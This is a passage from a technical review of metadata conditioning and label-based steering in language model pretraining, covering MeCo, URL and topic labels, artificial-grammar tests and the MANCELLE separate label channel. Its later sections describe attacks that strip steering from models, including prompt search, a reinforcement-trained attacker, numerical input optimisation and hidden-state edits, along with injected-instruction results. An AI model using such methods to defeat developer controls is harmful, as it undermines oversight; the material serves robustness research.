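Most users will not type a tag, so a conditional model also has to handle text without one. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, measured how much performance on such text drops when every training document has a label. They trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text and put the website's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document. They tested the models on ten benchmarks without giving a website name.

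| Labels in training | Average score with no label at run time |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| On every document | 50.3 |
| On 90% of documents, mixed throughout | 56.4 |
| On every document for the first 90% of training, then none | 56.7 |

A model that always had labels in training lost 5.4 points when tested without them. Leaving the labels off a tenth of the data more than made up the loss, whether the unlabelled documents were spread through training or saved for the end. A model trained with the method in the last row, known as MeCo, matched an ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens while using a third less data. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

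The MeCo model still responded to labels after its unlabelled final phase. On commonsense questions with no worked examples, it scored 54.7 without a label, 53.6 with boards.4chan.org in front of the question, and 60.9 with www.factmonster.com, a trivia site. Gao and colleagues also chose a website name, sometimes an invented one, to suit each of the ten benchmarks. These names raised the MeCo model's average score by 0.5 points and the ordinary model's by 0.1. The Wikipedia label made both models' output less toxic, with a larger effect on the MeCo model. An ordinary model has also seen website names in its training text, so only the difference between the two models is due to training with labels.

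Labels can speed up learning even if they are meaningless. When Gao and colleagues replaced each website name with a random string, the average stayed at 56.7. Unlike with shuffled labels, pages from the same site still shared a string, so the result suggests that the model learned faster because the labels grouped similar documents together. Random strings would be much less convenient for steering, since nobody could guess the string for a trivia site or invent a new one.

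### Which labels to write

The labels that speed up training most are not always the best for steering. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They compared three labels: the full web address, a quality score, and a topic with a format, such as "Health" and "Knowledge Article". Each model saw an empty label on 10% of the documents. Only the web address sped up training. The model trained with it matched the ordinary model's final benchmark score after 60 billion tokens. MeCo gave no gain on their data and benchmarks.

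To steer the models, Fan and colleagues amplified the effect of the label. The model scores each possible next token twice, with and without the label, and the program combines the results:

score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

If a word scores 2 without the label and 3 with it, γ = 1 gives 3, the normal score with the label, and γ = 1.5 gives 3.5. The formula uses both predictions, so it works well on a model trained with labels only if that training included label dropout.

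GPT-4o rated the models' continuations of 50 health prompts from 1 to 10. With γ = 1.5, the topic label raised the score of the model trained on such labels from 8.01 to 9.07, but slightly lowered the ordinary model's score, from 7.75 to 7.66. On history prompts, the labelled model rose from 5.35 to 7.15 and the ordinary one from 5.19 to 6.04. But when the label was a quality score, the ordinary model did better on history prompts, scoring 7.04 to the labelled model's 6.45. Too much amplification spoiled the text, as it does with steering vectors. At γ = 4, a fashion label led the model to write that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "he wore too much jewelry".

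In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) separated the effect of labels in training from the effect of labels in the prompt. They trained matched models on news articles with or without the source's web address, country and continent. They then tested the models on questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency releases census figures. A model succeeded on a question if changing the country in the prompt shifted its preference to the right answer for both countries.

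| Model size | Trained without labels, label in the prompt | Trained with labels, label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Most of the control came from naming the country in the prompt, which also works on a model trained without labels. Training with labels added 1.7 points for the smaller model and 2.8 for the larger. If Mukherjee and colleagues had compared the two kinds of model but put the label only in the prompts of the one trained with labels, they would have credited the training with the entire 24.1%, because a model that gets the same prompt for both countries can never switch between them.

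More detailed labels seem to teach the model more. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the work on web addresses, found no benefit from a quality score with three possible values, with a benchmark average of 46.6 against 46.7 for the ordinary model. A two-digit score raised the average to 47.3, as did topics that a language model described freely rather than chose from a fixed list. This suggests that labeling toxicity with a graded score or the type of abuse might teach a model more than "good" and "bad", though such labels would be harder to assign reliably.

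### Where to put them

When the label comes at the end of the text, the model has to predict it from the passage instead of using it as context. In *Beyond URLs*, free topics in this position also brought the average to 47.3, and the three-value quality score, which had not helped at the front, reached 47.1. The two-digit score reached only 46.8. The model trained with this score predicted it very accurately, but probes found less information about the topic in its hidden states than in those of the model trained with the three-value score. Fan and colleagues suspect that the model with the two-digit score focused on predicting it at the expense of other skills.

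They also probed for a document's author, topic and quality, leaving the label empty. Probes on the ordinary model were the least accurate for all three, which is good evidence that labels in the text can make concepts easier to detect. But the probes were small neural networks, so the result does not show that the concepts became more linearly separable.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used a special warning token as a label, inserting it at random positions in every harmful passage, amounting to 5% of the passage's length, and never in safe text. The 1.7-billion-parameter model thus learned to predict the token wherever text looked harmful. At run time, a search procedure compares several candidate continuations, discards the half most likely to be followed by the warning token, and keeps the most fluent of the rest. Nobody has to supply a label then, but the method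 works only if the model can recognise harm from the text itself.

Maini and colleagues measured how often the model complied with harmful requests after further training on school mathematics, which tends to erode safety training. The rate was 38.8% with ordinary data and 43.8% when they kept only the safest text, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that some toxic data can help. Adding rewritten versions of harmful texts, refusals and moral lessons lowered the rate to 20.0%. The tags and the search together brought it to about 8%.

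A model that was trained with the tags only during instruction tuning complied with about 30%. Maini and colleagues conclude that the tags must be present from the start of training. This agrees with Korbak and colleagues' results on early tagging, but the size of the gap may be misleading because the late-tagged model had ordinary pretraining, so it appears to have also lacked the rewritten texts and refusals.

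### What a label lets the model skip

A label at the front makes one part of prediction easier and gives the model less practice at another. Without a label, the earlier formula for toxic and harmless text applies, extended here to any number of sources s:

P(next token | text) = the sum, over all sources s, of P(next token | text, s) × P(s | text)

With a label that names the source, the sum disappears:

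P(next token | text, s)

With the label in the text, the model no longer has to estimate where the text came from, P(s | text). Castillo and colleagues consider this protection against misleading context. But a model that has learned to rely on the label may estimate the source badly when the label is missing.

Take two equally common sources, Wikipedia and Reddit, and suppose that the next word is slang with probability 0.20 on Reddit and 0.01 on Wikipedia (again, the numbers are invented). The text so far contains some clues, words that are four times as common on Reddit. After one clue, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of Reddit, which makes its probability 0.8. The correct probability of slang is therefore

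0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.162

After three clues, the odds are 64 to 1 and the correct probability is 0.197. A model with the label "Reddit" can give the right answer, 0.20, before seeing any clues.

When there is no label, a model trained without labels and a model trained with them make different errors. The first learned to weigh the clues correctly, but it often couldn't identify the source of its training text, so its estimates for slang are too close together, at 0.18 on Reddit and 0.03 on Wikipedia instead of 0.20 and 0.01. The second learned the correct estimates for slang but gives the clues too little weight, treating each as only twice as common on Reddit as on Wikipedia.

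| Clues in the text | Correct probability of slang | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.150 | 0.137 |
| 3 | 0.197 | 0.178 | 0.179 |
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.197 |

With one clue, the model trained without labels is closer to the correct answer, and with three the two models are almost equally close. With six, even a model that uses clues poorly can identify the source, so the model trained with labels is closer because it has learned each source better.

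### A test with artificial grammars

In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) looked for this trade-off in an artificial language where they knew the source of every sequence. Each sequence starts as a single symbol. At each of five levels, a set of rules replaces every symbol with two or three new ones, so the final sequence has between 32 and 243 symbols. Each level has two sets of rules to choose from, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars.

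The label consists of up to five binary digits, each indicating which set of rules produced one level. Higuchi and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on labels that included none of the digits, the first one, the first three or all five. They hid the whole label in half of the training samples, a much higher rate of label dropout than the 10% that was enough for web text. They replaced missing digits with blank tokens to keep all inputs the same length, and computed the loss only on the sequence itself, so the models differed only in how much the labels revealed.

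The models trained on labels predicted the next symbol much better when the label was supplied, but all four models did equally well without it. Higuchi and colleagues measured the loss at five positions in the sequence, and the models never differed by more than 0.0005. A developer who checked only the loss on unlabelled text would have concluded that the labels did no harm.

Higuchi and colleagues fitted linear probes to recover the digits from the hidden states of five neighbouring tokens, with no label in the input. After a five-token prompt, probes on the models trained with three or five digits performed close to chance, while probes on the model trained without labels did notably better. The gap had largely closed by 50 or 100 tokens. So training with labels made the labelled property harder to detect from short text, the opposite of what someone adding labels for monitoring would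 want.

Finally, they gave each model the start of a sequence, again without a label, and checked whether it could complete the sequence without breaking the rules. The table gives the share of grammatical results.

| Digits in the training label | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
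| 5 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

After a five-token prompt, the models trained with three or five digits almost always failed. The three-digit model recovered completely by ten tokens and did better than the unlabelled model from then on. The five-digit model needed longer prompts to recover and never gained a clear advantage. Training with one digit did almost no harm on the shortest prompts and helped on longer ones.

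To explain these results, Higuchi and colleagues split the prediction into three steps: guessing the label, guessing the grammar given that label, and predicting the text from the grammar. Writing G for the grammar and j for the label, a model without a label at run time needs

P(next token | text) = the sum, over all j and G, of P(next token | text, G) × P(G | text, j) × P(j | text)

Labels make the middle term easier to learn because they narrow down the possible grammars, but they make the last term, the guess at the label, worse. When the prompt is long, the label is easy to guess and the model benefits from what it learned about each grammar. The label is harder to guess from a short prompt, and a bad guess makes the output that follows worse.

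This fits the probes and the completions but is harder to reconcile with the loss. If the five-digit model is so much worse at inferring the grammar from five tokens, it should also be worse at predicting the next token, yet its loss at that position was within 0.0001 of the unlabelled model's. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that an improvement in one term offsets a worsening in the other, but it would be surprising if the two cancelled so exactly at every position. Perhaps the completions exaggerate small differences. When two symbols are almost equally likely, a tiny shift in probability can change which one the model writes, and a single wrong symbol makes the whole sequence ungrammatical.

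The results with even shorter prompts are another reason to treat the exact figures with caution. With a one-token prompt, the one-digit model scored 0.20 ± 0.40. If the second number is a standard deviation, every repetition must have scored exactly 0 or 1, so the result probably depended on very few distinct completions. The scores at five tokens may have the same problem to a lesser extent. The probes support the direction of the effect, but the fall from 0.81 to 0.00 may overstate its size.

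Label dropout did not prevent any of this. Half of the training samples had no label, yet the models were still poor at inferring the source from a few tokens. Dropout keeps a missing label from disrupting the model, as in the tests on web text, but it does not guarantee that the model infers the concept as well as a model trained entirely without labels.

### How far this carries to natural text

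Natural text shows a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* tested models on benchmark questions with an empty label and either zero or five worked examples in the prompt. The table gives each labelled model's average score minus the ordinary model's, in percentage points.

| Label in training | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| Quality score | −0.9 | −0.1 |
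| Topic and format | −0.4 | 0.0 |

All three labelled models did better relative to the ordinary one when the prompt was longer, as expected from the artificial-grammar results. But with short prompts, the worst of them was less than a point behind the ordinary model. Differences this small could partly be chance, and they are far smaller than the collapse in Higuchi and colleagues' experiment.

One reason may be that words carry more information than abstract symbols. Five symbols give little indication of which of 32 grammars produced them, whereas "lol this guy is an" is almost certainly not from an encyclopaedia. Labels for natural text also determine much less of what follows. A full label in the artificial language specifies every rule of the grammar, but two toxic comments may have nothing in common except their toxicity, so the model still has to use the text even when it has the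 label.

The probes in *Beyond URLs* favoured the labelled models, but Fan and colleagues took the hidden states from the hundredth token of each document. By that point, Higuchi and colleagues' labelled models had largely caught up with the unlabelled ones, so the probe results are consistent with those from the artificial grammars. MeCo's good scores without a label came from prompts with five worked examples, so they do not show that an unlabelled final phase of training solves the problem for short prompts.

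For toxicity, the main concern is short, ambiguous opening messages. In a model trained with labels, a probe that works well on whole forum comments might miss the first signs of abuse, even if the model predicts ordinary text as well as one trained without labels. This can be tested with little compute by fitting the same probe to both models after 5, 10, 25 and 100 tokens, with the label left out.

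Higuchi and colleagues advise against labels that reveal more than the model could infer from a typical prompt. Fan and colleagues found that more detailed labels taught the model more, but their benchmark prompts contained five worked examples. A developer whose users write long documents can probably use detailed labels. Until someone has run the probes on short natural text, a coarse label is safer for a chatbot that must judge a conversation from its first line.

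## Giving the label a separate input channel

When a label is written into the text, the rest of the text can weaken its effect, and Korbak and colleagues found that hostile prompts could partly override it. Castillo and colleagues' models, MANCELLE-3B (3 billion parameters) and MANCELLE-400M (412 million), take in text through one part of the network and labels through another. Conventional software keeps commands apart from data for a similar reason, so that nobody can run a database command by typing it into a web form.

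### Labels taken from another model

A developer who labels only toxicity has to start again if another concept turns out to need steering after training. Castillo and colleagues therefore wanted labels for hundreds of concepts at once. They used a sparse autoencoder to extract them from Gemma-3-4B, an open language model that had learned its concepts without labels.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, set out a common version:

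feature values = encoder(hidden state)

kept values = the K largest feature values, with the rest set to zero

reconstruction = decoder(kept values)

Training brings the reconstruction as close as possible to the original hidden state. Since only K features can contribute at a time, many features each come to respond to one recognisable thing, such as legal language or recipes.

The autoencoder for Gemma has 65,536 features, many of them redundant or uninterpretable. Castillo and colleagues kept the 16,261 that were neither too rare nor too common and that a language model rated as consistent. They inspected 150 features themselves and agreed with about 80% of the language model's ratings. They then merged features with similar descriptions and chose the groups that best covered the training text, which left 844 units. To label a document, they cut it into segments of roughly 256 tokens and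 counted a unit as present if any of its features was active anywhere in the segment. Nobody checked the labels against the text, so any errors in Gemma's features carry over.

### Making the model rely on the signal

Each segment comes with a list of some of the units present in it and some of those absent, typically around a dozen of each. An encoder processes this list, and the part of the network that generates text receives the encoder's output through cross-attention, which lets one part of a network use information from another. The encoder receives no information back.

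The flow is also one-way for a tag at the front of the text, because a language model reads from left to right and later text can't alter the tag's hidden states. Unlike a tag, the signal in the separate channel has its own attention step, so a long conversation can't crowd it out. Each segment also gets a fresh signal, and users can't type a unit into the channel.

The model might ignore the channel when the preceding text already makes the continuation obvious. To discourage this, Castillo and colleagues spliced documents at 15% of segment boundaries, joining the text to a continuation from elsewhere in the dataset. The preceding text is misleading at these points, so the signal is a better guide to what follows. The signal also lists as absent the units that were prominent in the original continuation.

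An auxiliary loss also trains the model to predict which units will be present in the next segment. When nobody supplies a signal, the model uses these predictions instead. The final stage was fine-tuning on 1.2 million conversations. In 29% of them, another language model wrote the reply around a randomly chosen concept, which gave the model practice at following unlikely signals in a chat.

### What the signal is worth

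Castillo and colleagues measure the value of the signal by its conditional mutual information with the text:

I(Y; F | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F)

Here C is the context, Y is the next segment, F is the signal and H is uncertainty. The formula measures how much the signal reduces uncertainty about the next segment when the context is known.

Suppose eight continuations are equally likely after some context, four toxic and four harmless. Identifying one of eight takes three yes-or-no questions, so the uncertainty is 3 bits. The label "toxic" leaves four continuations, or 2 bits, so it provides 1 bit of information. If the context is so hostile that only the four toxic continuations are possible, the uncertainty is 2 bits with or without the label, and the label provides no information. Splicing makes the harmless continuations possible again, and the label again provides 1 bit.

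A model that ignores the channel cannot get its average loss on a segment below H(Y | C), but one that uses the channel can get it as low as H(Y | C, F). This explains why training on informative labels and spliced text makes a model rely on its labels. It does not explain why the labels need a separate channel, because the same signal written into the text would have the same mutual information with the segment.

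The reduction in loss also disappears once the model uses its own predicted signals, because it derives them from the context and they add no new information. The signal helps in training because Castillo and colleagues compute it from the segment that the model is about to predict, so it can reveal a lot about that segment. An earlier version of MANCELLE-3B that received the true signals answered 92% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a general knowledge test, while the final version, using its own signals, answered 35% correctly.

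### Steering on ordinary prompts

Castillo and colleagues steer the model in two ways. Conditioning calculates its target as a difference between means, using the units instead of hidden states. NL Steering gets its target from a one-sentence description. In both cases, the strength setting controls how far the target replaces the model's own predictions. An automatic judge scores the replies from 0 to 2, as in Wu and colleagues' AxBench.

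The closest comparison at this size is Pythia-2.8B, an open model that Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned on their conversations without the steered replies. They then fine-tuned two versions of it on the steered replies, with the concept written into the prompt. Prompt SFT gets the concept as an instruction, and SteerLM SFT gets it as a list of units with levels. Another baseline, LoRA, trains a small set of extra weights for each concept.

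| Model and method | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, Conditioning | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| MANCELLE-3B, NL Steering | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| Pythia, difference between means | 1.11 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Pythia, LoRA | 0.89 | 1.85 | 1.17 |
| Pythia, prompting | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia, Prompt SFT | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
| Pythia, SteerLM SFT | 1.13 | 1.96 | 1.06 |
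| Qwen2.5-3B, prompting | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |
| SmolLM3-3B, prompting | 1.21 | 1.98 | 1.45 |

MANCELLE-3B expresses concepts far more strongly than the unlabelled Pythia does at any usable level of fluency. It roughly matches prompting on Qwen and SmolLM3, which trained on over twenty times as much text and write more fluently. But Prompt SFT beats it on all three scores. Castillo and colleagues note that the comparison favours Prompt SFT, which is trained and tested on the same kind of instruction. SteerLM SFT lacks that advantage but still matches NL Steering. So on ordinary prompts, putting labels in the text during fine-tuning is enough for strong steering.

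The effect also increases unevenly with steering strength. At half strength, Conditioning scores 0.37, barely above the 0.27 of unsteered replies, and most of the rise to 1.31 comes in the last third of the range. Replies at full strength can be odd. When NL Steering pushed MANCELLE-3B towards loans and mortgages, its answer to why Kobe beef is expensive compared the price to "the balance on a high-interest corporate loan". Human raters matched the automatic judge's concept score 60% of the time and each other's 54% of the time, so small differences in the table mean little.

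### Prompts that push the other way

The separate channel should matter most when the text and the signal conflict. Castillo and colleagues tested this with three kinds of attack, each adding something to the user's message that is meant to remove the concept from the reply. In the prompt search, a language model proposes requests and keeps those that lower the concept score. The trained attack uses a model trained by reinforcement learning to write such requests. The numerical attack optimises input vectors that need not correspond to any words. It requires full access to the model and is harsher than anything a user could type.

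The table shows concept scores for 50 concepts. The starting scores are those from the prompt search and differ slightly for the other attacks.

| Method | Start | Prompt search | Share kept | Trained attack | Numerical attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, Conditioning | 1.33 | 1.23 | 92% | 1.33 | 1.06 |
| MANCELLE-3B, NL Steering | 1.16 | 1.02 | 88% | 1.16 | 0.97 |
| Pythia, Prompt SFT | 1.66 | 1.41 | 85% | 1.14 | 0.56 |
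| Pythia, SteerLM SFT | 1.26 | 0.92 | 73% | 1.01 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompting | 1.24 | 0.32 | 26% | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| SmolLM3-3B, prompting | 1.22 | 0.24 | 19% | 0.35 | 0.41 |

The 26% for Qwen makes prompting look better than it is, because Qwen's unsteered replies already score 0.29. Relative to that baseline, the search removed about 97% of what the steering prompt had added. The replies also became more fluent, so the attacker ended up with a usable model. By the same calculation, conditioning kept about 91% of its added effect.

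Prompt SFT comes much closer to Conditioning. Under the prompt search, it keeps a smaller share of its score than Conditioning but finishes with a higher one, so a developer who expected only that attack would prefer it. Conditioning does better under the other two attacks. The trained attack defeated Prompt SFT on 21 of the 47 concepts that Prompt SFT had steered successfully, and Conditioning on 2 of its 37. Under the numerical attack, Prompt SFT's score fell to about half that of Conditioning.

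All of MANCELLE-3B's results under attack are at full strength, where the target completely replaces the model's own predictions. At lower strengths, hostile text could influence the signal through those predictions. Most of the concepts are topics, such as rental services, so the experiments do not show how well the channel would suppress toxicity when a determined user tries to elicit it.

### The matched models at 400 million parameters

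Pythia and MANCELLE-3B differ in their training data as well as their labels, so Castillo and colleagues ran a stricter test. They trained two models on text alone, using MANCELLE-400M's source data and recipe. One has 399 million parameters, close to MANCELLE-400M's total. The other has 286 million and matches MANCELLE-400M except that it lacks the encoder and cross-attention.

| Model and method | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
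|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-400M, Conditioning | 1.51 | 1.53 | 0.85 |
| MANCELLE-400M, NL Steering | 1.45 | 1.48 | 0.80 |
| 399M control, LoRA | 0.93 | 1.63 | 0.98 |
| 399M control, prompting | 0.76 | 1.60 | 0.89 |
| 286M control, LoRA | 0.86 | 1.56 | 0.95 |
| 286M control, prompting | 0.84 | 1.45 | 0.89 |

Steering vectors reached concept scores of about 1.4 on the controls, but only by ruining the quality of the text. After the attacks, Conditioning scored between 1.25 and 1.50, while no method on either control scored above 0.93. The controls kept about the same share of their scores as MANCELLE-400M did, so at this size the labelled model scores higher after the attacks because it started higher.

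This is good evidence that the method as a whole makes a model more steerable, but weaker evidence that the labels are responsible, since the controls never learned to use labels in any form. The controls also seem to have been trained on the steered conversations without the signals, so their training data included replies on strange themes that nothing in the input explained. That may have made them less responsive to the prompt. A control with shuffled signals would help, as would one with the units written into its text.

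The steerability came with weaker benchmark performance. MANCELLE-400M scored 0.154 on a combined set of benchmarks, where 0 is chance, compared with 0.221 for the larger control and 0.213 for the smaller one. On MMLU, it answered 21% of four-choice questions correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing.

Splicing explains only part of the gain. At full strength, MANCELLE-400M scored 12% higher on steerability than a version trained on unspliced documents. Splicing did not affect fluency, and resistance to the prompt search was similar with and without it.

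### Where the protection ends

The channel keeps text from altering the signal, but the signal must enter the hidden states to affect the output, and an edit there can cancel it. Castillo and colleagues subtracted a steering vector for each concept and measured how much of the concept score they could remove while keeping at least 80% of the original fluency. They removed 39% for Conditioning, 35% to 43% for LoRA, 51% to 65% for steering by a difference between means, and only 10% to 16% for prompting, the easiest method to undo with words. Against someone who can edit hidden states, MANCELLE-3B is no safer than models steered after training.

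The numerical attack also becomes much stronger when it can set the inputs to more of the network's layers. In MANCELLE-3B, each token feeds extra vectors directly into 14 layers. Letting the attack choose those vectors freely lowered the score under Conditioning from 1.33 to 0.38. Real words do not produce such extreme vectors, and when the attack could use only mixtures of real tokens, Conditioning kept 91%. The text channel is therefore secure against text only because ordinary tokens can add little to those layers.

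NL Steering can fail even without an attacker. When Castillo and colleagues described what the model should avoid, the description steered it towards the unwanted concept, because the method selected units that matched the topic and didn't account for the negation. A developer who typed "no insults" might get more insults. Reversing the signal for the concept worked well, and suppressed concepts with less loss of fluency than the baselines.

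Labelling also took a lot of compute. MANCELLE-3B was trained on only 54 billion tokens of text, repeated nearly ten times. The labels could be reused on each pass, so they took 5% to 10% of the compute budget. For a dataset used only once, labelling would take about half as much compute as the pretraining itself. Castillo and colleagues attribute MANCELLE-3B's slightly lower benchmark scores, such as 35.0% on MMLU against Pythia's 38.6%, to the repetition. MANCELLE-3B did marginally better than Pythia on one science test, ARC-Challenge. The larger deficit at 400 million parameters suggests that the design itself may also lower scores, though the smaller model was also trained on its data several times.

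### Is it the labels or the channel?

MANCELLE-3B had labels from the start of training and received them through a separate channel, so its results alone cannot show which of the two made it robust. The baselines cover some of the other combinations. The table gives the share of the concept score that remained after the prompt search.

| Labels in training | Control in the text | Control outside the text |
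|---|---|---|
| None | 26% and 19% (prompting Qwen and SmolLM3) | 84% and 75% (steering vectors on the same models) |
| In fine-tuning only | 85% and 73% (Prompt SFT and SteerLM SFT) | Not tested |
| From the start | Not tested | 92% and 88% (MANCELLE-3B) |

Moving control out of the text helps even without labels. On Qwen, steering vectors began at 0.87, well below prompting, but finished at 0.73, while prompting fell to 0.32. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, found the same for suppressing concepts when users told the model to ignore its instructions. On a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, the suppression score was 0.87 for a steering vector and at most 0.43 for a written instruction. The instruction had done better without attacks, though on a different set of concepts. Moving control out of the text doesn't guarantee that it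 will hold, however. LoRA works through the weights and kept only 54% of its starting score on Qwen.

Labels help even when control stays in the text. Fine-tuning Pythia on steered replies with the concept in the prompt raised its score from 0.34 to 1.41 after the prompt search. After the numerical attack, it scored 0.56, compared with 0.40 for plain prompting, so most of the benefit was lost. MANCELLE-3B's score of 1.06 under that attack is the best evidence that something beyond labelled fine-tuning matters, which could be the separate channel or hundreds of billions of tokens of training with labels.

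Other work has tested the effect of a separate channel by giving the baseline the same information in the text, with mixed results. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) separates instructions from data by rotating the input vector of each data token, which turns each pair of numbers (x, y) in the vector into (−y, x). The baseline used markers and an explanation in the text instead. After identical fine-tuning with no examples of attacks, the rotation cut the success rate of instructions hidden in documents from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. Adding a learned vector to the data tokens instead of rotating them gave almost no improvement over the markers, so the benefit depends heavily on how the tokens are separated.

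*System-Prompt Anchoring with Cross-Attention Layers* (Li, 2026) tests a dedicated route closer to Castillo and colleagues' design. New cross-attention layers give an existing model with 8 billion parameters direct access to the developer's instructions, but use no concept labels. Compared with a control that had the same number of new parameters but no such route, the route reduced the success rate of one attack, which fills the prompt with examples of bad behaviour, from 38% to 25%. It also raised accuracy on a test of following instructions from 62% to 69%. But the unmodified original model did better on both, at 10% and 71%. Li fine-tuned the new layers on only 50,000 examples and left the instructions in the ordinary text as well, so the experiment tests a route that was added late and was not the only source of the instructions.

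Tack and colleagues' method is the closest to using labels without a separate input channel. Their model learns to predict sparse autoencoder features during pretraining and inserts the predictions among its hidden states. A version with 1.38 billion parameters matched an ordinary model's performance with 21.5% fewer training tokens, and changing the predicted features steered its output. They did not test the steering against prompts that opposed it.

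The most useful experiment still to be run is therefore to train a version of MANCELLE-400M with the same units, splicing and fine-tuning, but with the signal written into the text before each segment. If this version withstood the attacks as well as the original, developers could get the same protection with an ordinary architecture. If it could be steered just as strongly on ordinary prompts but failed under attack, that would show that the original's resistance comes from the separate channel.

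## Tying the label to fixed dimensions or weights

Castillo and colleagues control how a label enters the network, but not where the network represents the concept. Other researchers use labels to fix that location, by reserving part of the hidden state or some of the weights for the concept. With these methods, the model infers the concept from the text, so nobody has to supply a label at run time. A developer who wants to change the concept knows in advance which numbers to edit.

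### Concept flags in the hidden state

Ye and Cui chose five concepts for Phi-3-Mini: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. They assigned each concept one to four of the 3,072 numbers in the hidden state, 16 in total, at the same positions in every layer. They then fine-tuned the whole model on 50,000 texts that other language models wrote for the purpose. A label records whether writing the text takes knowledge of the concept, so a text about the world's most popular pet gets the label "dogs" even if the word never appears.

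Training has two stages. Ye and Cui first write the correct values into the 16 positions, a fixed positive number if the concept is present and zero if it is absent, and then make the model produce them. The second stage adds an auxiliary loss, so that training minimises

total loss = next-token loss + λ × mean of (model's value − correct value)²

where the mean covers the 16 positions in all layers, and λ grows during training. After training, the flags were reliable from the fifth layer onwards.

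To test whether the model used the flags, Ye and Cui overwrote them at every layer. When they switched "dogs" and "animals" on and asked for a funny story, the model wrote about a dog named Rover. With "animals" on and "dogs" off, the story had an owl and a squirrel. The flags could also override the request, as when the model was asked for its favourite animal with "animals" off and "food" on, and talked about cooking.

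This evidence is eight printed completions of two prompts. Ye and Cui did not score steering over many prompts or compare it with a steering vector, so it is unclear whether flags steer better than the methods tested on AxBench, or how much they reduce fluency.

They did measure how reserving dimensions affects perplexity. On Wikipedia text, it rose from 11.04 to 11.16 with 16 reserved dimensions, 12.04 with 64 and 12.22 with 128. A handful of flags therefore raises perplexity only slightly, but the method would be hard to extend to hundreds of concepts. Even at one dimension each, the 844 units that Castillo and colleagues label would take up more than a quarter of Phi-3-Mini's hidden state.

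### Do the other copies fade?

The model could still represent each concept in its own way in the other 3,056 dimensions. Ye and Cui fitted linear probes to the tenth layer of the original model, then to the same layer of the flagged model, leaving out the 16 flag dimensions.

| Concept | Original model | Flagged model, flags left out | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 97.5% | 93.2% | −4.3 |
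| Food | 84.0% | 74.6% | −9.4 |
| Animals | 82.0% | 72.2% | −9.8 |
| Cats | 77.8% | 59.7% | −18.1 |
| Dogs | 70.2% | 59.9% | −10.3 |
| Average of the five | 82.3% | 71.9% | −10.4 |
| Finance (no flag) | 87.0% | 85.4% | −1.6 |

The drop suggests that the copies of the concepts outside the flags had weakened. Finance had no flag and barely changed, so general damage from fine-tuning is an unlikely explanation. The drop doesn't mean that the concepts became harder to monitor, since an observer can read the flags.

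The comparison lacks a model fine-tuned on the same texts without flags. Those texts were written around dogs, food and the other flagged concepts, so fine-tuning on them might have changed how the model represents these concepts more than how it represents finance. The copies also partly remained, since a probe could still detect programming 93.2% of the time without its flag.

### Anchoring a concept with few labels

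Ye and Cui's method uses a label for every text. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) needed labels for fewer than one example in a thousand in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, though their networks were far simpler. They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then rebuild it, on colours. The hidden state was a vector of four or five numbers, scaled to length 1.

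All examples trained the network to rebuild colours, and a second loss kept the hidden states from crowding together. Labelled examples of red had one further loss:

anchor loss = 1 − z · v

Here z is the hidden state and v is the direction chosen for red, such as (1, 0, 0, 0). The loss is 0 if z points exactly along v and 0.4 if z is (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). Fraser and Wielopolski labelled about 83 of 96,064 examples, or 0.09%, and deliberately made the labels noisy. In all 60 training runs, the model still represented red close to the chosen direction and similar colours nearby.

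They then removed red in two ways. While the network runs, suppression subtracts the part of the hidden state that points towards red, so a developer can switch suppression off. Permanent removal zeroes the weights that write to and read from red's dimension. The table shows how much each method raised the error in rebuilding a colour. For comparison, returning mid-grey instead of red would give an error of 0.25, and returning random colours would give about 0.33 on average.

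| Training | Removal | Red | Cyan | Lime and purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor only | Suppression | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Anchor only | Permanent | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Anchor and isolation | Suppression | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Anchor and isolation | Permanent | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With the anchor alone, permanent removal destroyed cyan as thoroughly as red because the network had used the same dimension for both. The anchor draws red towards that dimension but doesn't keep other colours out. Fraser and Wielopolski fixed this without additional labels by pushing every example away from the dimension early in training, then letting the anchor pull red back in.

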